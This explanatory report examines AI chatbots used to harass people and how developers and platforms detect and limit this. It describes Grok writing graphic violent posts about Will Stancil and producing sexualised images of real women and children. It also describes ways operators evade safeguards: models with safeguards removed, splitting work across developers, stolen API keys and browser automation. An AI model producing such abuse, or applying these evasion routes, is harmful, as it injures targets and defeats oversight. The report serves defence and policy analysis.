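The University of Pennsylvania's Brachio Lab has studied a different risk, that a model may bully the person using it. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn lab researches AI cyberbullying capabilities* (2025), the lab developed "evaluator agents", language models that prompt other models and check for signs of cyberbullying. Helen Jin, the doctoral student leading the project, used census data such as occupation and socioeconomic status to create profiles of different people, then examined how the models responded to each profile.

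Eric Wong's lab found that weaknesses in some models' reasoning can lead to cyberbullying behaviour. In Penn Engineering's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cyberbullying Behavior*, Wong argues that researchers need to profile each model separately because models have different strengths and weaknesses. The lab was also studying whether people from different cultures would regard the same answer as bullying.

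This work could help a developer find models that treat some groups worse than others, but it doesn't measure whether a model will obey an operator who wants to hurt someone else. A model could always be polite to its user and still write cruel messages for him to send.

### Why a mild message can pass

Suppose the operator's program prompts the model for a short, sarcastic comment on Maya's post about lunch, and the model returns a remark that she must have been hungry. A filter that checks only that remark is unlikely to block it, even if it is the fifth such remark she has received that day.

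The model's ability to recognise harassment depends on what the program sends with the request. If the standing instructions tell it to demean people with eating disorders, it has good reason to refuse to write even a mild comment. If they describe only a sarcastic character, the model may have no evidence that Maya is ill, that she has asked the account to stop, or that the operator has 39 other accounts. A more capable model can draw better conclusions from the context it receives, but it still has only that context to work from.

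A developer could train the model to refuse to write anything unkind, but it would then refuse many people who mean no harm. Novelists write bullying characters, comedians write insults, and teachers may want examples for a lesson about cyberbullying. People also ask for help with an angry reply to someone who has mistreated them. Anthropic therefore also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai.

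People with eating disorders sometimes ask chatbots to be cruel to them. *Character Flaws*, a study of harmful characters on persona sites by the social media research company Graphika, describes chatbots that users had built as companions for disordered eating. One told a Graphika analyst that it would send "meanspo", short for "mean inspiration", when a user was about to overeat. A developer should want to prevent that too, although it isn't harassment of a third person. From a single request, the developer may be unable to tell whether the text is for the user or for somebody like Maya.

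The pattern becomes clearer when the developer looks at a whole account. If an automatic check recognises only 1% of the operator's mild messages as abusive, his 2,000 requests a day would still raise 20 alarms. If the check also wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 10,000, an innocent customer with the same number of requests would average one false alarm every five days, so the operator would stand out.

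These rates are invented, and real alarms would be spread less evenly. A novelist writing a book about school bullying might set off dozens in an afternoon. Still, counting alarms by account lets a developer notice a campaign without deciding whether each sentence counts as harassment.

Refusals can also expose an operator they don't stop, provided somebody looks at the developer's records. If a model refused nine of every ten requests, an operator making 2,000 requests a day would still get 200 messages, or more if his program retried. But he would also leave 1,800 refusals a day in those records.

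### Usage rules

The major developers set rules for how customers may use their models. OpenAI uses its harassment policy to decide whether an answer in its tests is acceptable. Anthropic's usage policy forbids some uses and adds requirements for some sensitive ones. For instance, business customers who serve minors must add further protections.

Rules aimed at deception can be easier to apply than rules aimed at cruelty. Anthropic's usage policy lists "generating networks of fictitious citizen personas for deployment on live platforms" among the harmful areas it covers. That item is aimed at influence operations, but inventing 40 members of a support group would be much the same. A reviewer could object to the fake identities without deciding whether a seemingly harmless remark is an insult.

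A rule against harassment will deter few people who already intend to harass someone. It mainly gives the developer grounds to close an account, even when no single message would justify closing it. Legitimate companies that build products on the model can also learn from the rule what they must prevent, though they may not enforce it well.

### Finding and closing accounts

Developers have found people using their models to write for networks of fake accounts. The best-documented examples are political, and some involve governments, but a harasser's requests could look similar.

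In 2025, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. The users first asked ChatGPT to analyse posts about politics and suggest themes for replies. They then requested large batches of comments, usually no more than ten words long. Dozens of TikTok accounts and some Facebook accounts posted them. Many of the comments simply praised the president, and few would have looked alarming on their own.

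OpenAI could tell what the short comments were for from the users' other activity. The users stated in their requests that they wanted to flood comment sections on Facebook, and they used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the operation. OpenAI also found the comments posted online.

The more work an operator gives to a hosted model, the more the model's developer can notice. OpenAI said that people who used ChatGPT throughout a scheme to get remote jobs under false identities became more efficient but also exposed their methods. The support-group operator faces the same trade-off if he asks a hosted model to choose the targets, write the messages and keep notes on the replies.

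Banning an account interrupts the operator's work but may not end it. OpenAI believes the group behind the Philippine comments tried several times to return after the first bans. Each return takes the operator some time, and the developer can check new accounts for familiar instructions or payment details. Bans achieve much less if the developer doesn't look for the operator's new accounts.

Threat reports describe selected cases. They demonstrate that developers can detect coordinated commenting, not that they reliably detect cruelty towards one person.

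### Operators outside the developer's view

#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor operators who run the model themselves. It can set rules for using the model when it releases the files, but it usually has no way to find out when someone breaks them.

Some banned users switch to other models. Anthropic told Axios that it had seen people turn to open-source models after its safeguards or enforcement made Claude too much trouble to use. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the government of Mali ended up running its system locally with other models. An individual harasser has fewer resources than a government but also needs much less from a model.

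Developers of open-weight models can still train them, before release, to refuse requests to harass people. This will stop some people, particularly those who don't know how to change a model or don't care enough to try. But further training can remove much of the protection, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake for every customer at once.

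#### Persona sites and shared access

Persona sites add another company between the developer and the person misusing the model. A site can pay for access to a hosted model and offer it to thousands of users, whose requests all reach the developer through the site's account. The developer may not know which requests came from the same person. If it closes the account, it also cuts off users who have done nothing wrong.

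Graphika examined five large sites for creating or sharing characters, including CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI, the two that Florence used to imitate a professor. Among the chatbots active at the end of January 2025, it found more than 10,000 that portrayed sexualised minors or offered role-play involving them. Some were advertised as able to run through the APIs of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the characters were reaching those models through services that the models' developers didn't run.

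The study covers characters that people create for their own use or share with others who want them. It doesn't measure how many imitate classmates or former partners, so it can't establish how common Florence's method is. But the method requires little skill, since the study shows that someone with no technical knowledge can publish a character in minutes. More experienced users exchange advice in online communities.

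Most of the sites have some safeguards. Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote the study, told CyberScoop in *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* that many of the companies are small startups still learning how to deal with abuse, and that their moderation and their incentive to moderate vary. He thought many harmful characters were more likely to result from a lack of resources and experience than from malice by the companies.

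A developer has more influence over sites that access its model through its service than over people running an open-weight model at home. It could require each site to attach an anonymous code to a user's requests, so that the developer can spot a pattern of abuse by one person without learning their name. It could also require sites to act on complaints and remove characters that imitate private individuals. Threatening to withdraw access gives a site a reason to comply, unless it can easily replace the model with an open-weight one.

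Graphika also found people exchanging API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to a model's developer. Once several people use the same key, the account no longer identifies one operator.

Stolen keys create a worse problem. Anthropic describes criminals who took AI keys from companies they had hacked and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those criminals were stealing data, but someone could also use a stolen key to run a connected chatbot that harasses people. The account would lead investigators to the company that lost the key, and closing the account would hurt that company before it hurt the chatbot's operator.

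#### Several developers at once

An operator can also divide the work among hosted models from several developers. One model might summarise Maya's public posts, another might write replies, and a third might help maintain the program. The first request could look like research, and the third like ordinary programming. Only the developer of the model that writes the replies would receive anything openly abusive.

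The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, split the agent's work among several companies' models, so each company could see only part of what it did. Developers can partly address this problem by sharing information about accounts they ban, as OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes do with other companies. Sharing is easier to justify for a large criminal operation than for a private quarrel in which one company suspects a customer of harassment.

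#### No view of the published message

Even the developer of a hosted model may not know whether anyone posted the text the model generated. Investigators can search public posts for text that matches a model's answers, as OpenAI did with the Philippine comments. They can't search most private messages or closed support groups, so abuse there is harder for a developer to confirm, even when it has a copy of all the generated text. OpenAI has observed that the threats it investigates are rarely limited to one platform, so a full account often requires records from several companies.

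If a user's instructions clearly ask for help in tormenting a named person, the developer can refuse and close the account without proving that the user sent anything. Proof matters more when the request is ambiguous, as requests for mild messages often are.

### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

A developer can recognise a campaign only if it keeps records long enough to compare requests. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that anyone using Claude Fable 5 must accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. The support-group operator would send about 60,000 requests in that time. If Maya complained after two weeks and the developer had kept no records, the developer could examine only the requests he sent after her complaint.

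Storing conversations also affects people who have harassed nobody. They use chatbots to discuss illnesses, relationships and problems at work. Maya might ask a chatbot how to answer the accounts that insult her, and her description of the abuse could set off an alarm. Some people will avoid asking for help if they think an employee may read the conversation, and stored conversations can also leak.

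Monitoring an abuser also means storing information about his targets. Each request from the operator's program may contain Maya's posts, details of her treatment and notes about her sister. She has no account with the developer and never agreed to give it this information. Deleting the records protects her privacy but may destroy the best evidence against the abuser.

Closer monitoring brings less benefit as more abusers move to open-weight models, where the developer can't monitor them. Ordinary customers who stay still lose privacy. It would be hard to justify having employees read large numbers of private conversations in the hope of finding a few harassers, especially if the worst of them have already left.

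A better, more limited system would have software check exchanges, count the alarms each account triggers and pass only the most suspicious accounts to a person. The developer can delete the other records after a fixed period. This system still intrudes on customers' privacy and will make mistakes, so people whose accounts the developer closes need a way to appeal. But it can catch someone who sends thousands of abusive requests without exposing everyone else's conversations to human readers.

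Automatic counting works less well for a man who requests three cruel messages a week about his former partner, because his account may never stand out. A complaint from her could be more useful than closer monitoring. If she gave the developer an exact copy of a message, the developer could search its recent answers for the same text and examine the account that requested it. Her copy would also provide evidence the developer otherwise lacks, that someone had sent the message.

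If a developer searched its records for a harassing message at the target's request, it would need safeguards, because people could use such requests to find out whether someone they know had used a chatbot. The developer could investigate without telling the person who complained what it found. The target would also have to guess which company to ask, and no company could find a message generated by a model running on the bot operator's own computer.

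## How far can the social platform prevent it?

A social platform can stop abuse no matter which model wrote it, because every message has to pass through the platform to reach the target. It can limit what software may do with an account, search for accounts run by software, and suspend them. X did all three in 2026, which made automated replies harder to send in bulk. But platforms still struggle to tell a program from a person. Harassment can also succeed when only the target reads it, while much of the platforms' work against bots concerns spam and propaganda, which fail if few people see them.

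### X's rules for automated accounts

X allows automation, but its *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, forbid almost everything the support-group operator does. Software may reply to people or mention them only if they have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, for example by messaging the account. Following the account isn't enough. The software may send one reply per interaction and must give people an easy way to opt out. The rules also forbid unsolicited private messages in bulk. Anyone who wants to run a bot that replies with AI-written text needs X's written approval first.

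In its guidance for app makers, X also requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in their profile and link to an account that a person manages. Even an approved AI bot may not pose as a human. X forbids app makers to infer anything about a user's health, so a program that used X's data to work out who has an eating disorder would break the rules before it messaged anyone.

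Like the developers' rules against fake identities, these rules let X suspend the 40 accounts without deciding whether a remark about Maya's lunch is abusive. But X first has to discover that software is running the accounts, because the operator won't ask for approval or switch on the label.

### The limit on automated replies

On 23 February 2026, X began enforcing part of its ban on unsolicited replies through its API. According to X's documentation, ordinary customers can now reply through the API only if the author of the original post has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. The technology reporter Dwayne Cubbins writes that the limit applies to the Free, Basic, Pro and Pay-Per-Use plans, but not to Enterprise customers or "Public Utility" apps.

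X has restricted two similar actions. X's *Create or Edit Post* states that quoting another person's post through the API now requires an Enterprise plan. Ordinal, which makes software for managing social media posts, reproduces an error message that X shows on some plans when it refuses a new post that mentions other people. OpenTweet, which sells a similar tool, reports that ordinary posts and private messages were still available in August 2026.

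The table applies these rules to Maya.

| What the program does | X's rules | Ordinary API access |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Maya's post | Only if she has invited contact. AI-written replies also need X's approval. | Blocked unless she mentioned or quoted the account |
| Mentions her in a new post | Only if she has invited contact | Blocked on at least some plans |
| Quotes her post | Allowed, but not as spam or abuse | Blocked without an Enterprise plan |
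| Sends her a private message | Only if she has invited contact | Open |
| Posts about her without mentioning her | Allowed, but not as abuse | Open |

If Maya mentions an abusive account when telling it to stop, she seems to meet X's condition for letting it reply to her again. The rules would then require the account to leave her alone, but the API might still accept its reply.

The remaining options also cost money. OpenTweet puts the price of an ordinary post at 1.5 cents, so 2,000 posts a day would cost $30, more than seven times the $4 assumed earlier for the model's text. Somebody with a grudge might pay that, but posts that don't mention the members would reach few of them.

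The largest gap is that the API limit doesn't affect software that operates X's ordinary website through a browser. X forbids this kind of automation and threatens permanent suspension, but it has to recognise the software first. Some operators evidently got around the limit, since in July, five months after it took effect, X found 42,000 accounts that were still automating replies with chatbots.

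### Other platforms

Other platforms also try to keep bots from contacting people uninvited, though they do it differently. The following rules applied in late 2025.

Telegram's official bots can't message a person who hasn't contacted them first. This protects people better than X's rule on private messages because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. But Telegram also lets developers build their own versions of its app, and software can use one to run an ordinary account, which can message people first.

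Discord labels its official bots and forbids people to automate ordinary accounts. Only someone who manages a server, Discord's name for a community, can add an official bot to it. A support group on Discord can therefore keep official bots out, but it may not be able to keep out a program that runs on an ordinary account.

On Messenger and Instagram, Meta generally lets businesses using its messaging API write only to people who have written to them, and only within 24 hours of the person's last message. Bluesky, whose network is open to outside software by design, tells bot makers to interact only with people who have tagged the bot.

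Reddit requires app makers to get approval before they use its API, but leaves much of the enforcement to each forum's volunteer moderators. The forum r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI, but researchers linked to the University of Zurich still posted AI-generated comments there for four months.

All these platforms have more control over software that identifies itself as a bot than over a program that uses an ordinary account. A harasser therefore has good reason to use an ordinary account, so the platforms also need a way to detect programs that do this.

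### Why the fox8 clue no longer works

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet in 2023 because some of its accounts had mistakenly posted a stock phrase from ChatGPT's refusals. Once found, the network looked suspicious in other ways. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the network, and many used photos stolen from other sites, often selfies. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts outside the network that had also posted the phrase.

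The phrase is a much weaker clue now. Newer models word their refusals in more varied ways, and a better program doesn't post them at all. Models with their safeguards removed, like most of those in the 2026 agent campaigns, rarely refuse. Even in 2023, the search could find only botnets with careless operators.

The other clues may not help detect harassment either. The fox8 accounts shared links to promote websites and replied to one another to look popular. The support-group operator has nothing to sell, so his accounts don't need to do either.

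### How accurate is detection?

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* distinguishes three levels of detection, based on one account's profile and history, the text it posts, or the behaviour of many accounts together. Text has become the least reliable of the three.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared two bot-detection programs on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The first used only the text of each profile and one post, and classified 77% of the accounts correctly. The second used account history, such as age, number of followers and how complete the profile was, and classified 92% correctly. Katyal then altered the bots' posts to look more like human ones, for instance by removing extra links and capital letters. This made the text-based program less accurate but did not affect the other one, which did not use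 the posts.

The 92% probably overstates how well the method works. The collection dates from before ChatGPT, and 46% of its human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so many of the humans were prominent people who were easy to tell apart from bots. Account age was one of the biggest differences between bots and humans in Katyal's collection, but most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old.

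False positives, meaning people whom a detector mistakes for bots, are a bigger problem on real platforms than in the laboratory because real platforms have many more humans than bots. Katyal's results imply that the history-based program wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans. According to Social Media Today, Twitter long maintained that no more than 5% of its profiles were fake. If 5% of 100,000 accounts were bots, the program would catch about 4,450 of the 5,000 bots but also flag about 4,800 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be human.

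A platform could flag fewer people by acting only on the strongest signs, but it would miss more bots. It could also respond to a weak suspicion with something milder than suspension, such as asking for a phone number, as Twitch let its streamers do after the hate raids.

#### Bots that reply to strangers

Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (*TBTrackerX*, 2026) studied accounts that behave more like the support-group operator's. In March 2024 they set up an X account that posted short requests for help, each containing a word likely to attract bots, such as the name of a cryptocurrency wallet. The posts received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. Most of the words were meant to attract scams or illegal offers, but a few attracted ordinary freelancers.

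Several bots often replied to the same post with slightly different versions of one message, which helped them get past filters for duplicates. By the end of December, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the malicious bots, depending on the type of campaign. At least a third had escaped suspension for about nine months. X has tightened its rules since then, so it may suspend a larger share today.

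Akhtar and colleagues compared methods for detecting bots. The best scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many bots a method catches with how often its flags are correct. The bots were mostly scammers, which have to steer people towards a payment or an email address. A bot that only insults people leaves fewer such clues for a detection method to use.

#### Looking at the whole campaign

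The support-group operator would be easier to catch if X examined all 40 accounts together. Each sends 50 messages a day to the same 400 people, and varying the wording doesn't hide the shared targets.

However, real members of a support group also write mainly to one another, some of them dozens of times a day. A detector that checks only for busy accounts with the same contacts could flag them. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends testing detectors on very active but innocent users, because tests on randomly chosen people make detectors look better than they are. It also warns that a detector trained on its own earlier guesses can repeat its mistakes and suppress minority voices.

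The members' reactions would help separate the two. If dozens of people block or report the same accounts, those accounts are unlikely to be friends of the group. Huang and colleagues suggest hostile attention gradually focusing on one person as another early sign. A platform could look for this by counting what each person receives as well as what each account sends.

Attackers can also turn a platform's defences against the target. In 2017 hundreds of bots suddenly followed Joseph Cox, a reporter who had just written about pro-Kremlin bots, and Twitter temporarily suspended him. Krebs on Security (2017), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, suggested that the attackers were probably trying to get Cox suspended. Krebs had been the target of a similar campaign. A platform therefore shouldn't treat contact with bots as evidence that an account is a bot.

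### X's removals in 2026

In late July, Bier announced the removal of the 42,000 chatbot accounts. He said most of them were used to post about artificial intelligence and build an audience, in the hope that AI companies would pay for promotion, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026). Some spammers had used Grok, X's chatbot, to write replies until X blocked that method. Bier attributed 99.99% of the spam on X to financial motives.

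Bier's figure, taken literally, would leave about four of the 42,000 accounts with any other motive. He was presumably speaking loosely, but the motive affects which remedies work. A platform can discourage spammers by making spam unprofitable, but that would not deter a man who torments his former partner with no expectation of making money.

He may also be less persistent than a professional. Bier described one spammer who changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous method. Bier said X now takes 12 to 18 hours to respond, compared with months at the old Twitter. This is a real improvement, but the support-group operator would send 1,000 to 1,500 messages in that time.

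The July removal followed larger ones. According to Social Media Today, X announced in October 2025 that it had removed 1.7 million bots that were spamming replies, and on 9 April 2026 Bier said it was suspending 208 bots a minute. At that rate it would suspend almost 300,000 a day.

These totals show that X is making an effort, but not how many bots it misses or how many people it suspends by mistake. One user told Bier that X had labelled his account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes another user who thanked Bier but still saw so many automated replies that it felt as if millions of bots remained.

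Independent researchers could provide better evidence. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users about American elections. But X's guidance forbids app makers to use its API to analyse spam except where its rules permit it, which makes X's own numbers harder to check.

#### The Chinese accounts

X announced on 27 August that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Only about 200 of them had tried to turn Americans against AI data centres, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

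Darren Linvill, who co-directs a disinformation research centre at Clemson University, looked for those posts by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no likes, replies or shares, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said no real people had seen the posts.

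His search covered only the data-centre posts, so it provides no evidence about the other 199,800 accounts. But X seems to have stopped this part of the operation quickly.

Other companies had seen some of the same activity. In June OpenAI described people who had used ChatGPT to write comments about electricity prices. Fake accounts posted the comments on X with the same hashtag. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, thinks this was probably part of the same network. When one company identifies a network, the others don't always act on it. She recalls an earlier Stanford Internet Observatory analysis that found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them as part of influence operations.

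### Why low engagement is less reassuring for harassment

SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that the group OpenAI described also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying.

Engagement, like OpenAI's Breakout Scale, can miss the harm that harassment does to its target. A post about electricity prices fails if nobody reads it, but an insult could make Li feel worse without getting any likes, replies or shares. A private message has no public engagement to measure.

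A platform that investigates the most widely seen posts first would therefore get to Maya's messages last. Audience size matters when the abuser wants to humiliate someone publicly, as with the false video about Mahrang Baloch, but much less when he wants to wear down the recipient.

Fast suspension still helps against large-scale harassment. If X suspended each of the support-group operator's 40 accounts after three messages, he could send only 120 messages before he needed new accounts. To keep sending 2,000 a day, he would need almost 670 new accounts daily, which would be expensive and conspicuous.

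Suspending accounts helps less when there is a single target. Ten accounts that each last for three messages could still send 30 insults to one former partner, and she has read them by the time X suspends the accounts. Preventing the abuser from opening new accounts and offering settings that keep strangers' messages from reaching her both matter more for her than removing the old accounts.

### What targets can do

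Limits on who can reply are among the most effective tools a target has. On X, for example, they can let only the accounts they follow reply to a post, or protect their account so that only approved followers can see their posts. These settings work without X having to determine whether a message was sent by a person, through the API or by a program using a browser.

If Maya accepts replies only from people she knows, a new member of her support group with the same illness can't answer her. The group could instead ask experienced moderators to check newcomers, but this takes time and exposes the moderators to the abuse.

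Many platforms let people filter what they see by muting words or hiding notifications from accounts that are new or that they don't follow. Muting words works poorly against a language model, but filtering by account works better, at least until the chatbot's operator obtains older accounts. Hidden messages may include a threat that the target needs to know about, so it can help to have a friend look through them.

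Reporting gives the platform evidence it might otherwise miss. X's *California Terms of Service Report*, which describes its policy as of 2023, defines targeted harassment as malicious, unreciprocated targeting of individuals. The definition includes accounts dedicated to harassing one or more people, so it would cover all 40 of the operator's accounts.

The word "unreciprocated" could count against someone who answers back, as the dissident Hui Bo did, because a moderator who sees only one exchange may mistake the harassment for a mutual quarrel.

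Members of a group can make a stronger case together, because a report about a single mild remark is easy to dismiss, while a list of 40 accounts that have all been writing to the same people shows the pattern. They should save the messages, with dates, account names and links, before they report or block anyone, because the posts may disappear once the platform suspends the accounts. They can also report the accounts as fake or automated.

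### A bot that argues with trolls

Marcus Hutchins, the British security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, has tried answering abuse with his own chatbot. According to Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026), he disliked the usual advice to block trolls and move on. He argued that when the people best able to ignore a troll do so, the troll finds someone who will be hurt more.

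When someone left a cruel comment under one of his posts, Hutchins looked through that person's history. If they appeared to be a serial harasser, he added them to a list. His program passed their later replies to a language model on his computer. The model's responses imitated a calm, confident person and were meant to annoy them enough to keep them writing.

Hutchins tested the bot for three days. One person argued with it for about 20 minutes a day. Another argued with it under the post in which Hutchins revealed the experiment, and continued after he told them they were talking to a bot.

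The bot held some trolls' attention, but that doesn't show it protected anyone, because nobody measured whether they left fewer comments elsewhere during those three days. Arguing with the bot might take up time they would have spent abusing strangers, or it might make them angrier. Hutchins is a well-known security expert who could treat the abuse as a technical problem, but Maya might not want a long argument about her illness under her own posts, even if she didn't have to write any of it.

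The operator may also choose the wrong person, because someone who is blunt or was defending themselves can have a history that looks hostile. Hutchins checked each account himself, but someone in a hurry could use a model to select accounts, and the program would then provoke people who had done little wrong.

His program has most of the parts of a harassing chatbot: a list of people, a model that pretends to be human, and instructions to annoy them. But the people on the list wrote to him first and can leave whenever they like. On X, a bot like this would need the company's approval and wouldn't be allowed to pose as a person.

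Viewers have asked Hutchins to release the code. If he did, other people would decide who counts as a troll, and some would put a critic or a former partner on the list. If the troll were also a connected chatbot, the two programs could keep answering each other until somebody switched one of them off.

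## What changes when the platform runs the chatbot itself?

When a platform runs its own chatbot, one company can stop the abuse at every step, but an abuser needs no software or technical skill to start it. The main example is Grok, whose developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), belongs to the same group as X. People on X prompt Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies publicly from its own account.

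Microsoft's Tay, an earlier company-run chatbot on Twitter, posted more than 96,000 tweets within 16 hours of its launch on 23 March 2016. Microsoft then suspended it and blamed a coordinated attack by users.

### The posts about Will Stancil

Will Stancil is a political commentator and civil rights researcher who ran for the Minnesota House in 2024. On 8 July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and Stancil was among the first to raise the alarm, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok*. Users then asked Grok for violent descriptions of him. It had refused such requests before, but now it wrote graphic accounts of rape and one of Stancil being murdered with an axe. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that Grok also posted instructions on how to harm him.

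Stancil counted hundreds of these posts by the end of the day. A CNN report carried by KEYT, a local television station, mentions several users who requested the sexually violent content, so the requests didn't all come from one obsessive person. The company eventually deleted the worst posts, but Stancil had already saved screenshots.

Grok's instructions had changed twice in the previous two days. On 6 July xAI published a new instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update brought back some old instructions about how to interpret users' posts, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled Grok.

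xAI blamed the old instructions, not the language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that those instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. This mirroring fits the attack on Stancil better than the instruction of 6 July does. A chatbot that mirrors a violent request will probably write something violent, whereas the 6 July instruction concerned controversial claims that could be substantiated, and a description of a rape is not such a claim.

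However, the two changes came so close together that outsiders can't separate their effects. xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on the night of 8 July. Either could have mattered. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond to people.

Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI apologised and said it had removed the old code and restructured the system to prevent further abuse. It also published Grok's new standing instructions.

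The users who asked for these posts presumably intended to degrade or frighten Stancil, but nothing suggests that the company that ran the chatbot chose him as a target. Hundreds of posts in a day would count as repetition under the UNESCO Chair's broader definition of bullying.

### Sexualised images of real people

The posts about Stancil followed a faulty update, but the larger scandal involved a feature that worked as designed. Grok can alter photographs, and by May 2025 some users were asking it to undress women in pictures posted on X. This became a trend in late December. A user gave Grok a photograph and a short request, and it replied publicly with the altered image.

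Most of the people in the photographs were women and girls. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others for blood and bruises. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported that users had made sexualised images from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child.

#### How many images did Grok make?

The published estimates come from samples. Reuters reviewed requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and found 102 attempts to digitally put women in bikinis. That would be about 600 an hour, but ten minutes is a very short sample, and Reuters counted requests rather than finished images.

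An analysis reported by Bloomberg estimated that Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined. The trend was already international news by then, so the figure is a poor estimate of Grok's usual output.

The figures for children are harder to interpret. Fortune reported an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About 2%, or 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and 30 of these showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The analysts judged age by appearance, so some of the 400 may have been adults.

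Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, but doesn't explain how the group reached it. The figure is a total for the platform, so it doesn't contradict the much smaller count in the sample of 20,000.

Grok's separate website and app produced more extreme material. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined 800 items recovered from them and found that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. The items weren't a random sample, so the share among everything Grok made there could be quite different.

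#### The restrictions

On 9 January X stopped Grok's account from posting generated images for users without a paid subscription. Everyone could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" feature or on Grok's website and app. A limit like this may deter some casual abusers, and it ties requests to a payment, but people could still pay to undress strangers in images.

On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. Later that month, verified users and people using the website or app could still do so. In March xAI restricted image generation on the website and app to paying subscribers as well.

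Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had acted faster, blocking Grok in January. All three restored access within about three weeks, Malaysia after X announced additional safety measures and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

The problem continued after these promises. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok continued to make sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented. In such cases, the user has already given the model a reason to refuse, so it doesn't need to infer one from context.

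### What one company can see and change

With an outside operator, no single company usually has both the instructions and the published abuse. Grok's owner has both.

| | A chatbot run by an outside operator | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the request | The developer of a hosted model, or only the operator if the model is local | The company, and often the public |
| Who sees the published post | The platform and the target | The company and the target |
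| Who handles the complaint | Usually the platform, which can't see the request | The company, which can |
| What the abuser needs | Software, a model and at least one account | An account and a sentence |
| Who can stop every copy of the abuse | Often nobody acting alone | The company |

Suppose a stranger asks Grok to ridicule Maya's post about lunch. He doesn't need 40 accounts, an API or a program that stores notes about her sister. The company could refuse the request, block the answer, delete it after it's posted or suspend the stranger. It could also change Grok's instructions to prevent similar answers to other users.

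If the stranger made the request in public, Maya also has better evidence than a target normally gets, because she can read the request and see which account posted it. By contrast, she may never learn that the support-group operator exists.

Grok is less useful for a sustained private campaign. Unlike the support-group operator's campaign, the abuse of Stancil and of the women in the photographs depended on people making requests, so it would have slowed once they lost interest. But a public chatbot lets many people act on a brief cruel impulse, which can create a pile-on even if none of them would have spent an afternoon writing abuse or editing a photograph.

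X's rules for outside bots are stricter than its practice with Grok. An outside bot may reply only to people who have invited contact. Grok replied to users who asked it to alter photographs of women, but the women themselves had not invited any contact.

Control over every step also helps only if the company uses it. xAI says its technical staff monitor Grok's behaviour on X, according to *groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the company's July 2025 statement, but the faulty update still ran for 16 hours. The first restriction on images came about two weeks after the trend took hold and eight months after the first reported cases.

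The company may have taken longer to stop the images partly because it had more to lose by doing so. Image editing was a selling point for subscriptions, while the violent posts about Stancil were embarrassing and had no obvious commercial value. A platform earns no such income from abuse by a chatbot that an outside operator runs.

Having one company run both the chatbot and the platform also removes a check. When two separate companies run them, either can catch what the other has missed, as OpenAI did when it traced its users' comments to accounts on other companies' platforms. If Grok's owner decides that a feature is acceptable, no other company has the records or the power to overrule it, so outsiders have to rely on journalists, regulators and courts.

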